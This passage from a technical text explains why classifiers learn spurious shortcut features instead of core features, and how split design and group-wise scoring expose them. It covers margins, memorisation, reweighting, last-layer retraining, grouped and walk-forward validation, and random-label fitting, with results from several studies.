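to the change in weight *i*. The product *yf* is called the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence.

If all the weights start at zero, the denominator is 2, so the average contribution is ½ for the core weight and ½ × 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious weight. The spurious feature's values are also ten times as large, so the first step changes the score 80 times as much through the spurious feature as through the core feature.

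In this example, the large values make the spurious feature easier to learn. In images, a feature can be easier to learn because it takes less computation to extract. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives the example of coloured handwritten digits whose colour correlates with their class. The network learns the colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit's shape becomes dominant only later.

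As the classifier becomes more confident, the denominator grows for correctly classified examples, so each contributes less. Suppose the classifier has learned only the spurious feature, which now contributes ±ln 9, or about ±2.2, to the score. The majority examples have a margin of 2.2 and a factor of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, down from ½. The exceptions have a margin of −2.2 and a factor of 0.9. Their effects on the spurious weight cancel out, since 90% × 0.1 = 10% × 0.9, so that weight stops growing.

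Both groups still increase the core weight, but more slowly. Each contributes 0.09 to the average, for a total of 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start. If only 1% of the examples were exceptions, the average would fall to about 0.02.

### Memorised exceptions

A slow increase in the core weight would eventually lead the classifier to classify the exceptions correctly if training continued long enough and it had no other way to fit them. Bayat and colleagues tested this on similar artificial data, in which the spurious feature again agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without noise features, the classifier learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the core feature and eventually classified new exceptions correctly. When they added noise features, the classifier reached zero training loss but still misclassified new exceptions.

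In the data of Puli and colleagues, the model can use the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Suppose training adds one exception's 298 noise values, multiplied by its label, to the noise weights. That example's margin rises by the sum of its squared noise values, which is about 298. Any other example's margin typically changes by only about √298 ≈ 17 in either direction, because the products of the two sets of noise values mostly cancel. Training can therefore correct the exceptions one by one without changing the other margins much. Once every example has a large margin, training accuracy is 100% and further training barely increases the core weight.

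Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Their result holds as the number of training examples grows without limit, provided that the noise features far outnumber the logarithm of that number and the spurious feature is large enough. The classifier then labels every training example correctly, but its prediction for a new example matches the spurious feature with probability approaching 1.

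On real images, they measured memorisation with the same kind of comparison as leave-one-out. They estimated how much more probability the network assigns to an example's correct label when that example is in the training data. Retraining the network for every example would take too long, so they used an approximation. The images came from Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most land birds have a land background and most waterbirds have a water background. Measured memorisation was higher for birds on the unusual background.

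You and colleagues found a related pattern in a network trained on the same benchmark:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

When the researchers set as many as three of the network's units to zero, training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the rare groups, but by no more than 2.2 points in the common ones. They conclude that a few units memorise the rare examples. Memorisation can explain the gaps of about 12 points between training and test accuracy in those groups. But the network also misclassified many rare training examples, so most of its errors on rare examples have another cause.

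### Why small weights favour the spurious feature

Learning one feature first doesn't by itself explain why training fails to replace it later, so Puli and colleagues studied the weights that gradient descent approaches if training continues indefinitely. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, these weights are proportional to the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

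The sum of squared weights can be smaller for a classifier that uses the spurious feature, even though that feature is wrong about the exceptions. Suppose the spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, and there are ten exceptions and 10,000 noise features. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of 1 and adds 0.01 to the sum, but it gives the exceptions margins of −1. Raising those margins to +1 with the noise features adds about 4 × 10/10,000 = 0.004. The total is about 0.014, or a little more after allowing for the noise weights' effect on other examples. This is far below 1, so the maximum-margin solution uses mostly the spurious feature and noise.

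Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are enough noise features for each exception, and the spurious feature is large enough. The classifier then gets at most half of new exceptions right.

In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy but scored below 40% on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Using the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on that data. The classifier had only 300 weights, so by Cover's count it had almost no chance of fitting 1,000 random labels. It could still fit the about 100 training examples where the spurious feature disagreed with the label, partly by using noise.

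A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example in these data the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that it increases again when a margin becomes too large. They tried four versions on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which the label correlates with mentions of groups such as races or religions. Worst-group accuracy improved with every version:

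| Benchmark | Standard loss | Losses that limit the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

These figures are averages over only two training runs. With the standard loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues think that high values of both can keep the margins from growing too large. Differences in these settings may explain why the 72.8% here is much higher than the 47.2% that Bayat and colleagues list for the same benchmark.

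### A proof for the XOR problem

The hallway light with two switches has a core feature that is hard to learn, because neither switch's position alone predicts whether the light is on. Computer scientists call this rule exclusive or (XOR). In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a third input that agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The other *d* − 3 inputs are random. They train a neural network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent, using new examples at every step so that it has no chance to memorise them.

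The proof follows each hidden unit through training:

1. In a very short first phase, the unit's weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as the unit's own weight in the output.
2. The spurious weight then grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the spurious input.
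3. For most of training, the majority examples have large margins. The spurious weight grows more slowly, and the gradient for XOR shrinks exponentially as the average margin increases.

Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR without the spurious input from a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*, ignoring logarithmic factors. When that input is present, after about the same number of training steps, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on exceptions as *d* grows.

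The theorem requires small initial weights, many examples per step, and a share of exceptions that shrinks faster than 1/ln *d*. The last condition is restrictive because there is no reason to expect the share of exceptions in a real dataset to shrink as the number of inputs grows. The theorem also covers only a limited period of training, so the model might still learn XOR later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar provide preliminary evidence that this can happen when the share of exceptions is constant. In a simplified calculation for one hidden unit, the margin from the spurious input settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR weights then grow at the rate

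$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so rarer exceptions mean a longer delay. In simulations with 100 inputs, XOR remained suppressed in a run with 10% exceptions. When the share of exceptions was large enough, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps and the network classified both groups correctly, although other units continued to use the spurious input.

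Both this result and the noise-free experiment by Bayat and colleagues suggest that a spurious feature often only delays learning of the core feature. If the network can memorise the exceptions during the delay, it may never learn the core feature well.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

If training neglects the core feature because the loss on most examples is already small, a loss that keeps providing a training signal on those examples should help. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by comparing discriminative and generative classifiers. A discriminative classifier, the usual kind, learns the probability of each class given the input, *P*(*y* | *x*). A generative classifier learns how probable each input is within each class, *P*(*x* | *y*), and picks the class with the largest *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*). A discriminative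 classifier may be able to classify most photographs from the background alone, but a generative classifier must model the whole photograph, including the animal.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test image, had the model remove it once for each class, and chose the class with the smallest error. For text, they trained a small language model with a marker for the class at the start of each comment, and chose the class whose marker made the comment most probable.

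They trained every model from scratch on five benchmarks and chose settings without information about the spurious features. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the harder test used the group on which the model did worst. For Camelyon, a collection of tissue images, it used images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. For FMoW, a collection of satellite images, it used images from a different time, in the region where the model did worst.

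| Benchmark | Standard, same source | Generative, same source | Standard, harder test | Best discriminative, harder test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

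The generative classifier did best on every harder test, but on CelebA it beat the best discriminative method by only half a point, and on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points on new comments from the same source. The very low discriminative scores on Waterbirds also depend on the experimental conditions, since standard training scored 66% or more on the worst group in the comparison by Bayat and colleagues.

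Li and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring gradients on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the gradient from exceptions started high and then also declined. In the generative model, both stayed at similar levels and rose slightly. These results agree with the explanation, but they come from only one benchmark.

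Training one text model to predict both the comment and its class left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61% for a generative model of the same size and design. The added task of predicting the comment therefore doesn't explain the generative model's advantage. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's greater size probably doesn't explain its advantage there.

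Generative classifiers can also use spurious features. In the cow-and-camel example, the weights of 2.20 and 2.94 came from the probability of each feature within each class, so a perfect generative classifier would also ignore the hump. In artificial data with a very reliable core feature, a linear generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both on data from the same source and on the exceptions.

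Another drawback of these classifiers is how much computation they need. For most of the image benchmarks, Li and colleagues added 100 different samples of noise to each test image and ran the model on every noisy version for both classes. They say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### Reweighting the rare groups

Developers can also keep the usual kind of classifier and give exceptions more influence during training. They can discard majority examples until the groups are equal in size, sample the rare groups more often, or give examples from those groups more weight in the loss.

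In the cow-and-camel example, 95% of the animals have the usual background and 5% don't, so each animal with an unusual background would count 19 times as much as one with the usual background. In the weighted data, the background is unrelated to the label, so its log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the hump keeps its weight of 2.20. The new classifier is right 90% of the time whatever the background, but on a random split of the collected data it scores 5 points lower than the old one.

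Giving some examples more weight in the loss can lose its effect if the model can fit every training example. Puli and colleagues explain that the maximum-margin solution stays the same because it must still give every training example a margin of at least 1, whatever that example's weight. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, but it leaves less data and makes overfitting more likely.

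To balance the groups exactly, all these methods need group labels for the training examples, so somebody must identify the spurious feature and record its value for each example. GroupDRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss, also needs these labels.

Just Train Twice does not need group labels for its training data. It trains one classifier briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The first classifier must stop training after it has learned the spurious feature but before it memorises the exceptions. Practitioners usually choose the stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so those data need group labels. When Puli and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 53.3%, lower than the 57.5% from standard training.

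Bayat and colleagues identify exceptions with held-out predictions instead. They train two networks, each on a random half of the training data, and have each network classify the other half. A network may have memorised the exceptions in its own half, but it tends to misclassify those in the other half. Their method, memorisation-aware training, uses these predictions to increase the loss on such examples when training the final network.

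| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| Memorisation-aware training | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| Memorisation-aware training | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 68.1% |

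These are worst-group accuracies from the comparison by Bayat and colleagues. They copied the results for Just Train Twice from earlier work, so small gaps between methods may come from differences in the experiments. On CivilComments, their own method gained less than a point over standard training when neither used group labels.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may compute the core feature in its earlier layers but give it too little weight in the last one, as with the separate hidden units in the XOR simulations. Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on data the network hasn't seen. This is logistic regression on the features the network has learned, so it takes far less computing time than retraining the whole network.

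The original method, deep feature reweighting, uses held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It needs group labels only for this data, not for the much larger training set. Later work found that retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data came from the same unbalanced source as the training data, which suggested that group labels might be unnecessary.

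Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining gave a large improvement over standard training when the groups were more evenly balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but none when the proportions were the same. They had first suspected a different cause, that training had drawn the features of each class so close together that the last layer no longer distinguished the rare examples, but their experiments on four benchmarks didn't support this.

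Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels, and it helps if it also makes the groups more equal. Another version, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class and γ is a setting. It also adjusts the weight for class size. With γ = 4 and classes of equal size, an exception with *p* = 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as a majority example with *p* = 0.99. Hill and colleagues attribute the gains from both versions mainly to this indirect balancing of the groups. Deep feature reweighting still performs best, but it requires knowing which groups to balance.

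## Choosing which part of the data to leave out

In a popular story about artificial intelligence, the US Army wants a neural network that can detect camouflaged tanks. In the version the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set and hold out the rest. The network classifies all 100 held-out photographs correctly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

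This probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source. The versions differ on what the network used, such as the angle of the shadows or a difference in film development, and on whether it also failed on the held-out photographs. Gwern thinks the story probably grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

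Yudkowsky's version is still a useful example because it includes a proper held-out test. The perfect score on that test rules out memorisation but not the weather rule, because the weather also matched the label in every held-out photograph.

### Leaving out whole groups

A different split can expose such a rule if the correlation varies within the collection, for example from one hospital to another. Grouped cross-validation holds out whole groups of examples instead of random ones:

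1. Record which group each example belongs to.
2. Set aside every example from one group.
3. Choose the features and settings and train a classifier, using only the other groups.
4. Score the classifier on the group set aside.
5. Repeat for every group, and report the separate scores as well as their average.

The right choice of group depends on where people will use the classifier:

| Left out | What the score estimates |
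|---|---|
| Random examples | Accuracy on more examples from the same patients, hospitals and period |
| Whole patients | Accuracy on new patients at the same hospitals |
| Whole hospitals | Accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data |
| The latest period | Accuracy on future cases after training on past ones |
| A whole dataset | Accuracy on examples that other people collected in other ways |

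Bledsoe's 1959 test on the handwriting of ten new writers was a grouped split.

Leaving out whole patients matters when each patient contributes several examples. If a hospital has ten scans of each patient and splits the scans at random, almost every held-out scan comes from a patient who also has scans in the training data. A classifier can then recognise the patient from an anatomical peculiarity and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that patient. Splitting by patient prevents this, but it doesn't expose a spurious feature that many patients share.

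Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, planted features of this kind in MRI scans from a collection of over 900 breast cancer patients. The task was to decide whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. Some patients had been scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and others at 3 tesla. For one experiment, the researchers took tumour slices only from patients with one field strength and tumour-free slices only from patients with the other. They divided these patients into training and validation sets, with no patient in both. They had already set aside 150 random patients for testing, without linking field strength to the label.

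They trained two kinds of neural network on each version of the data, so each cell below gives both results where they differ:

| Feature linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Whether the image is upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
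| Type of surgery planned | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |

The validation patients were all new to the networks, but field strength still predicted the label. Won and colleagues repeated the experiments on field strength and image orientation ten times with different patients and got the same pattern. People can't tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so inspecting the images would not have revealed the problem. Linking the type of surgery to the label did little harm, perhaps because the type of surgery is hard to detect in a single slice.

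Leaving out a whole hospital can expose features that depend on its equipment or local habits. In a well-known 2018 case, Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from different hospitals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how the classifier based its predictions on markers in the images that differed between hospitals. These markers correlated with the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

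An example shows how much such a marker can help. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 2% of the second's. A classifier gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score. Its AUC on a random split is 0.76, although it uses no information about the lungs. Within either hospital its AUC is only 0.5, so calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal the problem before anyone tested the classifier at a third.

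### Testing on a later period

A random split lets a classifier train on examples from later dates than the ones it is tested on, which can't happen when the classifier is in use. Walk-forward testing avoids this. The programmer sorts the examples by date and divides them into consecutive blocks. The classifier is trained on the first block and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on.

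A training example's label can depend on events that happen after the test period begins. Suppose the label records whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, and the test period begins on 1 February. The label of a patient who went home on 20 January depends on events up to 19 February, so nobody could have used it for training on 1 February. The programmer should remove such patients from the training data, a step that analysts of financial markets call purging.

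Roth measured how much random splits overstate performance on data with real dates. Walk-forward testing starts with small training sets, which would lower its scores anyway, so Roth compared it with random splits that used training sets of the same sizes:

| Datasets | Number | Average extra AUC from splitting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine dates, not financial | 14 | +0.023 |
| Columns that only sound like dates, such as hours worked per week | 23 | +0.002 |
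| Currency exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 |

Roth included the exchange rates as a control, assuming that they contain no pattern over time that a classifier could exploit. Among the 14 datasets with genuine dates, the effect was largest where the relation between features and label changes over time. Statisticians call this drift, and it happens, for example, when fraudsters change their methods.

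The average of 0.023 depends on a few datasets. Random splitting gave the higher AUC in only eight of the 14 datasets (57%). For credit card fraud, Roth gives an effect of 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but 0.013 on all 284,000. If the larger figure went into the average, that one dataset accounted for more than a third of it.

Roth tested a split by group on only one dataset, which records clicks on online advertisements. A random split gave an AUC about 0.01 higher than a split that kept all the examples of each advertisement together. Most public datasets can't be split by group, because people usually delete the columns that identify a person or group before uploading the data.

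### Testing on another dataset

The examples in a dataset usually share some features because of how people collected them. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) therefore trained each fake news or sarcasm classifier on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task. Each classifier started as a copy of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in 100 languages.

| Training dataset | Other dataset | Accuracy on held-out part of the training dataset | Accuracy on the other dataset |
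|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact | 92.9% | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | WELFake | 100% | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval | 78.7% | 64.0% |

Haroon also trained on the tweets in TweetEval and tested on the forum posts, but gives conflicting accounts of the result. According to one passage, the classifier gave nearly every post the same label in repeated runs. According to another, a technical error prevented the experiment.

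In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because genuine breaking news tends to be short. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words. The classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles "fake", and Haroon concludes that it had learned to treat long articles as fake. In ISOT, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so a classifier can get a perfect score by recognising the agency's style.

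The two Urdu results also show that the direction of the test matters. A classifier can make little use of length in Notri-Fact, and the classifier trained on it did much better on the other dataset. Testing in both directions can therefore suggest which dataset contains the stronger spurious feature.

### Why more examples from the same groups don't help

A test on 5,000 patients from five hospitals is much less precise than the number of patients suggests. Let *B* be the variance of the classifier's true accuracy between hospitals, and let *W* be the average variance of a single patient's result within a hospital. With *G* held-out hospitals and *m* patients from each, the variance of the average accuracy is

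$$\frac{B}{G}+\frac{W}{Gm}$$

Testing more patients at the same hospitals shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 8 percentage points:

| Held-out hospitals | Patients from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 250 | 1.9 points |

The usual formula for 5,000 independent patients would give 0.6 points. We also have to estimate the spread between hospitals from only five scores, one per hospital. Allowing for this with Student's *t* distribution widens the 95% margin from about 7 points to about 10.

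A test at a single new hospital gives no estimate of *B*, so it can't show whether the classifier will score similarly at the next hospital. The formula also assumes that the held-out hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the classifier, but hospitals that share data with researchers may be unusual in other ways, such as having newer scanners.

### Scoring each group separately

Builders can also train on every group and then score the held-out examples of each group separately. If *a_g* is the held-out accuracy in group *g*, and there are *G* groups, then

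$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g a_g,\qquad \text{average group accuracy}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g$$

In the cow-and-camel example, combining the label with the background gives four groups, one of them being cows on sand.

Worst-group accuracy is useful when the proportions of the groups may change. If a share *q_g* of future examples comes from group *g*, and accuracy on that group is *a_g*, overall accuracy will be the sum of *q_g a_g* over all groups, which can't be lower than the smallest *a_g*. A farm near a beach might have far more cows on sand than the photograph collection did, but the classifier's overall accuracy there would still be at least its worst-group accuracy. This assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same and that all future examples belong to groups in the test.

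A model can have high overall accuracy but do very poorly on one group. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments. Each of their 16 groups combined one of the two labels with one of eight kinds of people that a comment might mention, such as members of a particular religion. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%.

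The worst group is often also the rarest, so its accuracy is hard to measure. Delzer and Bender studied this with deliberately small datasets of 800 training and 200 validation images. In one of them, called Squares, each image shows a small red square on a grey background, and the classifier decides whether the square is dark or bright. The background's brightness predicts the label correctly in 98% of the images. The other 2% form two rare groups, each with eight training images and two validation images.

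Their network classified 195 of the 200 validation images (97.5%) correctly, but it got all four images in the rare groups wrong. On a test set with 400 images from each of the four groups, it classified only 51.1% correctly. The four validation images were enough to reveal a serious problem, because a network that was right 97.5% of the time in every group would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all four wrong.

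A group of only two images is much less useful for measuring accuracy or choosing between classifiers. Accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a classifier that guesses will get 100% a quarter of the time.

Delzer and Bender trained a network on tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. The hospital matched the label in 98% of the images. The two rare groups, where it didn't match, had only two validation images each, too few to measure accuracy reliably. The network got both images right in one rare group and both wrong in the other, so average group accuracy was 75.0%, while overall validation accuracy was 99.0%. On a balanced test set with 1,700 images per group, average group accuracy was only 55.3%.

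Delzer and Bender also compared methods for correcting such networks, and chose the settings by average group accuracy on the validation images. Some methods worked better with inaccurate group labels than with the true ones. GroupDRO, for example, reached 64.2% on Squares with labels from an automatic procedure and 61.3% with the correct labels. They think the choice of settings was unreliable because each rare group had only two validation images. The automatic procedure, which groups images by the parts that most influenced the network, also failed to produce usable labels for four of their nine datasets.

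With many small groups, the measured worst-group accuracy is also too low on average. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of 16 groups, and each group has 25 held-out examples. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will average about 65% by chance alone. If a builder picks the worst group on one held-out set and measures it again on another, its accuracy will usually rise, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

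### When no split can separate the feature from the label

In the tank story, no way of splitting the 200 photographs would have exposed the weather rule. Even if the researchers had held out one day at a time, every held-out photograph of a tank would still have been taken under cloud, and every one of empty forest in sunshine. Statisticians call such a feature aliased with the label, meaning that their effects can't be separated using the data.

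The clinic with two wards has the same problem. If it holds out the fever ward, its training data contain only healthy patients, so the classifier cannot learn what distinguishes the ill ones. Scoring the groups separately doesn't help, because there are no ill patients from the check-up service to score.

The remedy is to collect some of the missing combinations. Even a few can reveal that a network depends completely on a spurious feature. Suppose the tank researchers had photographed five tanks in sunshine and the network had called all five "forest". A network that was right 95% of the time on such photographs would get all five wrong about three times in ten million. But someone first has to suspect that the weather matters. The SpurBreast researchers could design their test because the records included each scanner's field strength.

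### Finding out what caused a drop in accuracy

A classifier can do worse on a new group because the group is harder, even if it uses no spurious feature. One way to check is to train another classifier on part of the new group and test it on the rest. In Haroon's results, the sarcasm classifier trained on forum posts lost 14.7 points when tested on tweets, getting 64.0% of them right. But a classifier trained on tweets got only 68.5% of held-out tweets right. Most of the drop therefore comes from the tweets being harder to classify, or from there being only half as many of them to learn from.

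Difficulty can't explain the drop on Notri-Fact, because a classifier trained on that dataset was right 95.3% of the time. Length is a plausible explanation, but Haroon's evidence for it is weak. Shortening every Ax-to-Grind article to its first 50 words, for both training and testing, lowered held-out accuracy only from 92.9% to 92.2%. Many real articles were already shorter than 50 words, so a classifier could still treat an article that reached the limit as fake. The two datasets also differ in subject, with politics prominent in Ax-to-Grind and cricket and films in Notri-Fact.

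A more direct test would be to keep the trained classifier, shorten the Notri-Fact articles, and see whether its answers change. The AUC would also help, because it measures how often the classifier scores a fake article above a real one. If the classifier still tended to do so, it had learned something useful, and its accuracy fell to 50% only because nearly all the new scores were on the same side of the threshold.

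Shortening the articles is an example of feature removal, in which a programmer removes a suspected feature from the held-out inputs and checks whether the classifier's answers change. To remove a feature, the programmer can shuffle one column of a table among the held-out patients, or cover the background of a photograph with grey. This test can mislead, since a classifier may make mistakes on grey backgrounds just because it has never seen one. Removing one feature may also change nothing if another carries the same information.

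A counterfactual edit instead changes the suspected feature to a realistic alternative and leaves everything else as it was, for example by moving a cow from grass to sand. Ravuru and Srivastava designed a program that looks for spurious features in text and then tests them with such edits. Their main example was a task with pairs of sentences, in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with contradiction. The program works as follows:

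1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
2. The program keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often when the pattern is present, using examples for which the label is wrong.
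4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. "The shop never opened" might become "The shop stayed shut".
5. A computer check confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged.
6. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls after the edit.

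For this task, the program found ten patterns that correlated with a label. Removing a pattern changed BERT's predictions in nine cases, but changed the predictions of RoBERTa, a related language model, in only six. One pattern had an especially strong correlation with its label, yet removing it had no clear effect on either classifier. So a correlation in the data is not enough to show that a classifier uses it.

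The edits seem fairly reliable, since a check of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. But a rewritten sentence differs from the original in more than one pattern. When several suspected patterns occurred together, the program removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The program also can't find features that are hard to express as a simple test, such as topic or writing style.

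Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to define groups in CivilComments, without labels for the people mentioned. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier research had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

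## What changes when the model is a large neural network

Large neural networks, like the linear classifiers in Cover's count, can fit almost any labelling of their training data. But many of them fit real labels perfectly and still classify new cases well, so a perfect training score isn't a reliable sign of overfitting.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs belong to ten classes. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on labels drawn at random:

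| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing gets 10% right. All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The small Inception network therefore had the same training accuracy and number of weights both times, but its two test accuracies are 76 points apart. Nobody could tell from the training accuracy and number of weights alone which version would work on new photographs.

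Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network called Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

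Even a fairly small network can do this. Zhang and colleagues prove that one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights are enough to fit any labels on *n* different examples with *d* features:

1. Choose *d* weights that give every example a different weighted sum, and sort the examples by that sum.
2. Add *n* hidden units. Each subtracts its own threshold from the weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. Set the thresholds so that the first unit is active for every example, the second for all but the first example, and so on.
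3. Set the *n* output weights in order. The first gives example 1 its label. The second corrects example 2 without changing example 1, and each later weight corrects one more example.

CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image, so about 103,000 weights would do. The small Inception network has 16 times as many.

These results undermined a standard explanation of why classifiers generalise. Learning theory often limits the generalisation gap by measuring how well a set of rules can match coin-toss labels. The measure, called Rademacher complexity, is

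$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=E_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

where each σ*ᵢ* is a coin toss worth +1 or −1 and *f* ranges over the available rules. For the clinic's 1,000 random columns it is about 0.7, because the best column typically matches 17 of 20 diagnoses and misses three. A network that can fit any labelling scores about 1, the maximum, and the theory then allows a gap of any size.

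*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the networks' success on new data with true labels can't be explained by supposing that they can only represent simple rules. If that were so, they would have had high training error on random labels, but they fitted those labels. Penalties on the weights don't explain it either. The small Inception network got 89.1% of the test images right when trained with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and it still got 85.8% without them.

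### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe error on new data as a U-shaped function of model size, because a model with too few weights misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied models beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. The error peaks at that threshold and then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent.

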